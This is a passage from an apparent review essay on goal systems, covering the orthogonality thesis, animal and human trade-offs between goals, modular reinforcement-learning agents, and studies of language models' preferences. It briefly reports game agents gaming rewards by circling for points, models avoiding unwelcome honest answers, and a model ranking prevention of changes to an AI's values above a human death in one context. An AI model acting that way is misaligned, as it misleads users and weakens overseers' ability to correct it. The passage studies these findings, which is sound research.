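- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else
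- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous rewards reversed

All three need little more than a description of the policy itself. A realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to separate their goals from their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details. Even if an observer found the realistic pair, reversing both the goal and the planner would give another pair that was about as simple and fitted the person's behaviour just as well.

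Someone who wants to help but doesn't know the goal may fall far short of it. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result that every policy falls short of the best policy on some reward function by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy on any reward function. This follows from the reversal argument. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, and let D be that gap. A policy that falls x short of the best on R is D − x above the worst, so it falls D − x short of the best on −R. Either x or D − x is at least D/2. For example, if there are ten hours to divide, an even split falls five hours short both for someone who wants as much time as possible on project A and for someone who wants as little as possible.

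People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour. The theorem does not rule out looking inside an agent for evidence of its goals. For instance, if nothing in a heating system responds to temperature, that is evidence that keeping the room at 20 degrees is not its goal.

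### Evidence of a mechanism

Some patterns of behaviour are good evidence that an agent contains a goal system. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* informally counts an agent as having goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. The thermostat passes this test, but the timer fails because the temperature it produces depends on the weather.

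A ball released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. The shape of the bowl guides it there, so the criterion can detect reliable direction without showing that the direction comes from the agent. One way to check is to change the surroundings. On a flat table, the ball no longer heads for the same spot, whereas a mouse looking for cheese will try another route if someone blocks the first.

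The size of the agent's task provides a second kind of evidence. In principle, an agent could do without any mechanism of this kind by following a table that lists a response to every possible history. But if a heating system reads the temperature every hour and each reading can take 40 values, there are 40²⁴ possible sequences of readings in a day, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and no physical table could have an entry for each. The thermostat replaces the table with one comparison. An agent that reaches the same outcome across that many histories must likewise contain something much more compact than a list of responses.

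Compactness and Armstrong's criterion together give good reason to accept the second reading of "goal system" for agents that reliably reach particular outcomes in a complicated world. Such an agent needs some mechanism that responds to differences between situations. Compactness alone is not enough, because "always twitch" is an even shorter rule than the thermostat's. The argument relies on how the agent behaves and how much it can store, not on the impossibility result.

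Showing that an agent explicitly represents a goal requires further evidence. One test is whether changing one part of the agent separately can give it a new goal. If someone changes the computer's stored target from 20 degrees to 16, it immediately makes new plans, perhaps heating at a different time of night to use cheaper electricity. Turning a thermostat's dial also changes the temperature it maintains, but the thermostat does not use the setting to compare plans, so it is debatable whether the dial represents a goal.

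Being able to change a goal separately is useful when goals change often, because the agent can apply what it already knows to the new goal. An agent whose goal never changes may manage with fixed responses as simple as the thermostat's. Armstrong notes that many agents, including people and neural networks, have no clear and separate utility function. This does not mean that they have no goals.

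### Whether intelligence determines the goal

Skill at achieving goals cannot by itself determine which goals an agent pursues. The knowledge that would help an agent heat a room would also help it keep the room cold, and it cannot do both. The impossibility result therefore rules out the simplest version of the idea that a very intelligent agent needs no separate goal system because it could work out its own goals. But reasoning might still lead every sufficiently intelligent agent to the same goals, or to a small number of them.

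Bostrom denies this in his orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version, taking intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in varied situations. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for example by requiring it to spend twenty years checking what its goal is.

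His best argument concerns a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, which he calls an Oracle. Suppose someone of ordinary intelligence has a goal G. They can ask the machine what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best achieves G. Together, the person and the machine then pursue G with great intelligence. Anyone who thinks great intelligence is incompatible with G must hold that no such machine can exist, or that it would stop working for a person with that goal. Yet any highly intelligent agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be odd if this ability could serve only a few goals.

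The argument shows only that such a combination is possible, and the pair may do badly if the person doesn't think of the right questions. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false. All the highly intelligent systems that people could build might converge on a small set of goals, or there might only be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He considers convergence very unlikely, since it would have to happen even when the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. His arguments against the second possibility are weaker.

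Current AI systems give the thesis some support. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that reinforcement learning can train a system to maximise more or less any reward function very well, if the rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended, and becoming better at collecting points did not lead them to adopt a different goal.

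### Reasoning about final goals

Critics of the thesis reply that people do question their goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which also includes the ability to question whether the goal is worth pursuing. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out which objectives matter and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that enjoying the game matters more than winning it.

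Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but think it needs new arguments for general intelligence. They imagine a system playing the board game Go that is intelligent enough to realise it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They ask why a system that can think so far beyond the board would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to assume that its reasoning would stop short of this.

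Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent needs some standard for judging a new goal. An agent that wants to maximise the number of paperclips might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still to maximise paperclips, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. An exception would be if a more powerful agent promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first agent changed its goal, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if the first agent didn't.

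On this view, the Go player's failure to conclude that killing people is bad does not show a lack of intelligence. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the conclusion may be false. If it means that killing people increases suffering, the system can conclude that this is true without having a goal of reducing suffering. The general's choices do not settle the dispute either, because giving up a battle to win the war changes only an instrumental goal, not the final one. The chess example gives Müller and Cannon more support, but one can reply that the adult wanted the child to be happy all along.

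That last move is suspiciously easy, because whenever someone appears to revise a final goal for a reason, one can say that the reason reveals a deeper goal they already had. The philosopher Steve Petersen (not the Petersen who wrote about incomplete preferences) presents this as a dilemma, which he names after David Hume, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). If an agent changes its final goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has not learned anything.

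Steve Petersen thinks an agent can favour some goals over others without relying on a further goal, because most goals are too vague to act on without further reasoning. An agent that wants to maximise paperclips has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody will ever have paper to clip. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the agent has to settle them by making its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible. He argues that this standard of coherence is substantial enough to guide the agent but too formal to be a goal itself. A person who wants to be happy likewise has to work out what happiness would consist of, and there is no sharp line between discovering a goal and finding a means to it.

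He then tries to show that coherence leads towards ethics:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Someone who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays might book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, knowing that she will want to cancel when the day comes. She is planning against herself.
2. If software can copy itself, there is no sharp line between its future self and another agent that shares its aims.
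3. The same is true of the past. The agent's designers have passed their aims on to it, so it has to consider what they wanted when it works out what its own goal is. Useful paperclips are then a better interpretation of the goal than useless ones.
4. Other people's aims are connected with the designers' in similar ways. An agent that tries to make all these aims fit together is already doing something very like ethical reasoning.

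Steve Petersen has limited confidence in this argument, estimating a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy. The argument's third and fourth steps seem the weakest, because an agent can know exactly what its designers wanted, and why, without wanting it too.

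Coherence also needs a starting point. If a utility function g satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so does −g, which makes the two equally coherent. An agent with a vague goal can use coherence to make the goal more precise, but coherence alone gives it no reason to prefer g to −g. Reasoning can therefore greatly change an agent's goals without being their only source.

Revising goals can still be worthwhile. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility presume that the agent has stable values. They find that agents who refine their values do systematically better than naive expected-utility maximisers, and that in bargaining this tends to leave everyone better off. This is evidence against treating fixed goals as a mark of rationality, though an agent must already have some values before it can refine them.

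### Moral truth and motivation

If some goals are objectively right, an intelligent agent might discover and adopt them. Häggström accepts that this could defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon, but only if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He admits that his defence would then be partly circular. He argues that an agent which gave up paperclips for something worthier never really had the goal of maximising paperclips, but this assumes that an intelligent agent could have such a goal permanently.

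Dung argues that the third claim is much stronger than what philosophers usually mean by moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with some motivation. In a 2020 survey that he cites, 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice and have no inclination to follow it, though they would say that the professor's statements are not sincere moral judgements. They can say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills people without hesitation, so internalism does not rule out such a machine.

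This is a strong reply, because the orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent pursues, and an agent can understand morality without pursuing it. The reply is less convincing about people, who do seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. But then most of what people care about would be merely instrumental, which is hard to believe of friendship or justice. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that training may fix the goals of AI systems independently of their reasoning, even if the same isn't true of people.

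Dung also says that the orthogonality thesis would be undermined by evidence that an agent must have certain goals to acquire certain abilities. Training a system to maximise an odd score in a video game is easy, but nobody has shown that an equally odd reward could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If it could not, the way an agent must learn to become intelligent would restrict its goals. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. It might stay wherever it starts, always end up in the same place, or, between these extremes, settle at one of several places depending on where it began.

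The impossibility result is compatible with all of these possibilities. It shows that even the most capable agent must favour some goals over others, but evolution, training, reflection or some mixture of these could determine which ones. So could something outside the agent. For example, a route-planning program can find the way to millions of destinations without favouring any of them, and a user chooses the destination by typing in an address.

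## How animals, people and AI systems choose between competing goals

An agent can choose as if it weighed its goals on a common scale without actually weighing them. Suppose an animal follows fixed rules: if it is cold, it seeks warmth; otherwise, if it is thirsty, it drinks; otherwise it eats. Its choices are consistent, and an observer could predict them by giving warmth three points, water two and food one, even though nothing in the animal has to contain those numbers. Researchers know much more about how animals, people and language models behave than about the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

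### Why one body has to choose

An animal cannot walk towards food and water at once if they lie in different directions. The physiologist Charles Sherrington described the nerve cells that control a muscle as a final common path, because every reflex that uses the muscle has to act through them. In 1975, David McFarland and Richard Sibly applied this idea to behaviour as a whole. Eating, resting and escaping all need the same body, so the animal needs some way to select which comes next.

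McFarland and Sibly argued that a single scale can describe an animal's choices between behaviours if those choices are consistent. An animal that is slightly hungry but close to rich food may be just as inclined to eat as one that is starving but can find only poor food. An observer can join all the states that produce an equal inclination to eat, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. Doing the same for drinking and resting puts all three inclinations on one scale, and the animal does whatever ranks highest in its current state.

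They also concluded that there must be "some trade-off mechanism built into the motivational control system", at a point where all the motivations converge. The physiologist Cabanac (1992) quotes this in *Pleasure the common currency*. The animal with the fixed list shows that consistency alone does not support their conclusion. Its rules must converge somewhere to produce one action, but it makes no trade-offs there.

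Some of the animal studies that Cabanac reviews can be explained by a fixed ranking of goals as well as by trade-offs. Pigs preferred feeding to regulating their temperature, steers showed the opposite preference, and sheep preferred drinking to feeding. To find trade-offs, an experimenter has to vary how much the animal stands to gain or lose.

In 1983, Cabanac and a colleague tested how rats choose between tasty food and warmth. For several weeks, the rats could eat only between ten in the morning and noon. They learned that once a week they could also find especially tasty food at the end of a maze, 16 metres from their shelter. On test days, the shelter was warm and held as much ordinary food as they wanted, but the air in the maze was at −15 °C. The rats ran out for short meals and hurried back to the warmth between them, eating as much as half of that day's food in the cold. Some got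 frostbite on their ears and tails. When the food in the maze was less tasty, they went only once or twice and spent less time there.

A rat that always put warmth first would never have left the shelter, and one that always put food first would have had little reason to keep going back. The rats were evidently trading warmth against food, which supports describing their behaviour with a common scale. Cabanac believes the scale measures pleasure, but the experiment cannot show this because the rats' choices were its only measure of their pleasure.

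Switching between needs also meant running 32 metres through freezing air on each trip. A rat that always attended to its most urgent need might run home after one mouthful, because its hunger had become slightly less urgent than its cold. A rat could stay for a whole meal and still be weighing hunger and cold on a common scale, as long as it compared whole plans, including the journeys, and not just the needs of the moment.

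In many laboratory experiments, however, animals divide their activity among options in proportion to each option's value, a pattern that psychologists call the matching law. If one of two options is worth twice as much as the other, an animal that follows the law gives it two thirds of its activity instead of all of it. Cabanac concedes that matching seems to describe animals better than maximising does when only food is at stake. Matching still requires the values to be comparable, and some experimenters have measured electric shocks as negative amounts of food.

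### Pleasure and discomfort in people

People can rate their pleasure, so Cabanac could measure it separately from their choices. In a 1983 experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour in a climatic chamber. They rated the temperature and the exercise separately at each of 25 combinations of slope, from level to 24 per cent, and temperature, from 5 to 25 °C. In other sessions, the experimenters set either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose cold air on a steep slope and lukewarm air on the level. Their choices fell in the region where the two ratings added up to pleasure.

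The choices also kept the walkers' heat production in line with their heat loss. Cabanac takes this as a sign that pleasure guides people towards what their bodies need. But the result also suggests a simpler explanation, that the volunteers were pursuing the single goal of a comfortable body temperature.

A 1989 experiment avoided this problem by setting cold against a video game, which does not affect body temperature. Twelve people took part in three sessions each. In one they played the game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another they rated their comfort while the room cooled from 25 to 7 °C. In the last they played while the room cooled, and could leave whenever they liked. If people maximise the sum of their pleasures, they should leave when the displeasure of the cold outweighs the pleasure of the game. The times Cabanac predicted from the separate ratings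 correlated at 0.98 with the times people stayed. People tended to stay three to five minutes longer than predicted, which he attributes to the time they needed to decide.

This is good evidence for a common scale, because the ratings came from separate sessions, and heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people left. But the study had few participants, and the experimenters asked for both ratings as positive or negative numbers, so they supplied part of the common scale themselves. Also, someone deciding whether to leave only has to notice which feeling is stronger, which doesn't require a scale that covers all their goals.

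Cabanac extends the theory to every kind of motivation, based partly on experiments from 1982 and 1986 in which people earned money by enduring cold or pain. They held out longer when the pay was higher, which shows that people trade money against discomfort. Cabanac assumes that they stopped when the discomfort outweighed the pleasure of the expected money, but the ratings covered only the discomfort.

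### How one goal crowds out another

Cabanac's volunteers could feel both the cold and the appeal of the game, but in daily life a goal can also win because the person is not thinking about the others. *A Theory of Goal Systems* (Kruglanski, Shah, Fishbach and colleagues, 2002) describes a person's goals and the means of achieving them as a network of mental associations. Goals compete for limited attention and effort, and an active goal tends to suppress the others. One act can serve several goals. Cycling to work, for example, can improve fitness and save money.

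In *Forgetting All Else* (2002), Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski tested whether people suppress rival goals. They asked people to name qualities they wanted to have, then flashed one of those words on a screen too briefly to be noticed. People then recognised the words for their other goals more slowly than they did after a neutral word, especially if they were strongly committed to the flashed goal. An agent that suppresses rival goals in this way can act decisively without constantly comparing its goals, but something still has to determine which goal becomes active.

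Some related findings have failed to replicate. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people did better at word puzzles after seeing words such as "win" and "achieve". Harris, Coburn, Rohrer and Pashler (2013) repeated the procedure in two experiments and found no such effect. They did not test whether one goal suppresses another, but the suppression experiment also relies on words to activate goals without people's knowledge.

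Something that serves two goals can seem less useful for each. In *The Dilution Model* (2007), Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski gave people a pen that was also a laser pointer. Those who had used the laser were less likely to choose that pen when they later needed to write. They may have taken the laser as a sign that the pen wrote badly, because an extra use would not have counted against the pen if they had only been adding up its uses.

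People also undo progress on one goal while pursuing another. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, asked dieters to mark how far they were from their ideal weight. Some used a 25-pound scale, which made the gap look small, and others used a 5-pound scale. When then offered an apple or a chocolate bar, 85 per cent of those with the 25-pound scale took the chocolate, against 58 per cent of the rest. Easing off as a goal gets closer can be sensible, since further progress adds less value if goals are compared on a common scale with diminishing returns. But the dieters with the 25-pound scale felt closer to their goal without being any closer than the others, so diminishing returns based on actual weight cannot explain the difference.

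Switching between goals takes effort even when the tasks are trivial. Rogers and Monsell (1995) had people switch every two turns between classifying letters and classifying digits. People were slower right after a switch, even when they knew it was coming and had more than a second to prepare. Someone who alternates between two projects therefore loses a little time at each switch, and may also finish neither.

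### Separate modules for separate needs

Researchers can build one artificial agent that combines its needs from the start and another that keeps them separate, then compare the two. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison in a simulated world with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The agent has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 at every step. The agent can see only its immediate surroundings and has 30,000 steps to learn where to go.

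One version is a single learner, which receives a reward whenever a combined measure of all four deficits falls. The other has four modules, each with a reward based on one deficit. Each module i estimates a value Qᵢ(a) for every possible move a, and the agent usually makes the move with the highest total,

Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + Q₃(a) + Q₄(a).

Each module measures need as the square of its deficit. Reducing a deficit from 4 to 3 earns 7 points, while reducing one from 2 to 1 earns only 3, so the most neglected need tends to have the greatest influence.

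The modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the single learner, which needed a long initial period of partly random moves to discover where the resources were. The modular agent did as well or better with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one module's goal serves as exploration for the others. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had encountered. The single learner's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The comparison did not favour the modular agent, because the two versions were about the same size and the researchers had chosen the discount factor that worked best for the single learner.

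The group's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), found the same advantages in various environments and found that modular agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The title refers to the old idea that a person consists of several selves.

These results support using separate drives for learning, but they are not evidence against a common scale. The modular agent adds its modules' values before every move, so it compares actions on a common scale, even though it has no such scale for rewards. The values are comparable because the designers gave every module the same formula and target level.

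Adding the values can also go wrong, because each module learns them as if it would control every later move. Suppose an agent can have food or water but not both. Food is worth 10 to one module and nothing to the other, water is the reverse, and waiting a step reduces the value of either by a tenth. Taking either one scores 10 in total, but waiting scores 9 + 9 = 18, because each module's value assumes that it will control the next move. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again and never takes either. In the simulated world the agent can visit every resource in turn, so it never faces a choice like this.

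It is unclear whether brains combine rewards early, as the single learner does, or later. Dulberg and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv that argues against the view that the brain computes economic values at all.

### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Language models can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

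P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of a half, the model chooses the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that in the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle of preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a circle a quarter of the time. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and in larger models the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

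This is strong evidence that large models' answers roughly fit a common scale. But part of the fit comes from easy comparisons, such as saving a life versus going into debt. A scale that settles conflicts between goals also has to be stable for hard comparisons.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when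 it was writing the school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no context.

A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits the post rather than what it would otherwise favour, and Trhlik and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. A single utility function could also cover all the contexts if it took context as an input. Even so, utilities measured in one context are a poor guide to the model's trade-offs in another.

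*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) looked for inconsistency within a single context. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model that values all outcomes on a common scale should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the curves showing how often a model chose each version, from worst to best, never fell. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. Letting a model reason before answering usually improved consistency, but larger models were not always more consistent.

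| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict, because a single dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Most curves rose overall, and a curve that never fell could usually fit the answers closely. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models often contradicted themselves even when they answered decisively, so random switching between close options does not explain all the failures.

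Incomplete preferences might explain some of these contradictions. An agent that does not rank two options may choose the first on one occasion and the second on another, even if the first has since been slightly improved. The ladders would record this as a contradiction because the models had to choose one option every time. The curves fell most often for religion and personal freedom, where unranked options seem likely. To test this explanation, researchers would have to let the models decline to rank a pair.

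### From answers to actions

A model's stated preferences may not match what it does, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These tendencies are stable, but they could come from several separate habits as easily as from a common scale for comparing goals.

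A 2024 experiment by Keeling and colleagues comes closer to Cabanac's. They gave language models a game in which scoring points came with a stated amount of pain, and several models gave up points as the stated pain increased (as reported in Berg and Kaiser, 2026, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*). The pain existed only in the instructions, so the result shows that the models made a trade-off but not that they felt anything.

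Strategic games are a harder test because the result also depends on what others do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured by direct questions did not consistently explain how models played. Estimating a model's preferences together with its imperfections as a planner gave better predictions, including some for games not used in the estimates. This suggests that some preferences carry over between games, although their estimated weights varied.

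A model may also have to judge somebody else's trade-offs. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. The result concerns how models judge a person's preferences and provides little evidence about the models' own preferences.

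### Conflicting principles

The written principles that developers give language models can conflict, just as goals can. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated 300,000 situations in which a model had to favour one value over another. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The study linked high disagreement to contradictions and gaps in OpenAI's published rules for its models. When a list of principles has no priorities or weights, the way a conflict is resolved depends on the model.

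AI models can disagree about even a single principle. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gave different models the same principles and asked which of two responses each principle favoured. The models agreed 82.8 per cent of the time on whether a principle applied, but only 72.2 per cent of the time on which response it favoured. Some of this disagreement came from inconsistency within each model, since repeated runs of the same model agreed on the favoured response only 80.5 per cent of the time. Two models could therefore weight their principles identically and still resolve a conflict differently.

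### Looking for a scale inside the model

Researchers can read and change all of a language model's internal activity, which they cannot do with an animal or a person. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, these predictions came close to the utilities fitted to the model's choices. This shows that the information is present in those models, but they may not use it to choose.

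Researchers can test whether a model uses a pattern in its internal activity to make choices by changing that pattern and seeing whether the choices change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B that predicted which tasks the model would choose. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the model's choices between pairs of tasks. The same direction also worked when the model was playing other characters, so at least part of the mechanism is shared between characters.

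Berg and Kaiser used a direction in models' internal activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant states. They had each model write about two imaginary zones with meaningless names, then reprocess the text while they added positive or negative activity to the passages about one zone. They stopped adding activity before asking which zone the model preferred. Although the words were identical in every condition, the added activity reliably shifted the choice in five of seven models, and adding more shifted it further. The effect was just as large when the passages described another person's visit. The models therefore seem to store something like "this zone is good", as they would need to do to compare goals on a common scale, though the experiment did not test choices between competing goals.

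Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts between values such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. If a model compares values on one scale, its comparisons should add up, so if honesty leads helpfulness by two points and helpfulness leads privacy by one, honesty should lead privacy by three. Che and Wu used a model's internal activity in some conflicts to make a prediction about a pair of values they had left out. Across five models, the predictions' average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

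They then used directions built the same way to change how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, resolved conflicts between values. For all eight pairs of values they tried, the responses moved towards the intended value. The average shift was 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to each pair and 3.2 for random directions. This is the best evidence here that part of a common scale exists inside a model and affects its choices.

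However, the predictions worked best for conflicts that involved helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and were weaker for conflicts between protective values such as honesty, privacy and fairness. With fewer pairs to learn from, the method ranked honesty and fairness incorrectly relative to privacy in some models. The shared direction may mostly separate doing what a user asks from holding back, so it may do little to predict how a model chooses between competing reasons to hold back.
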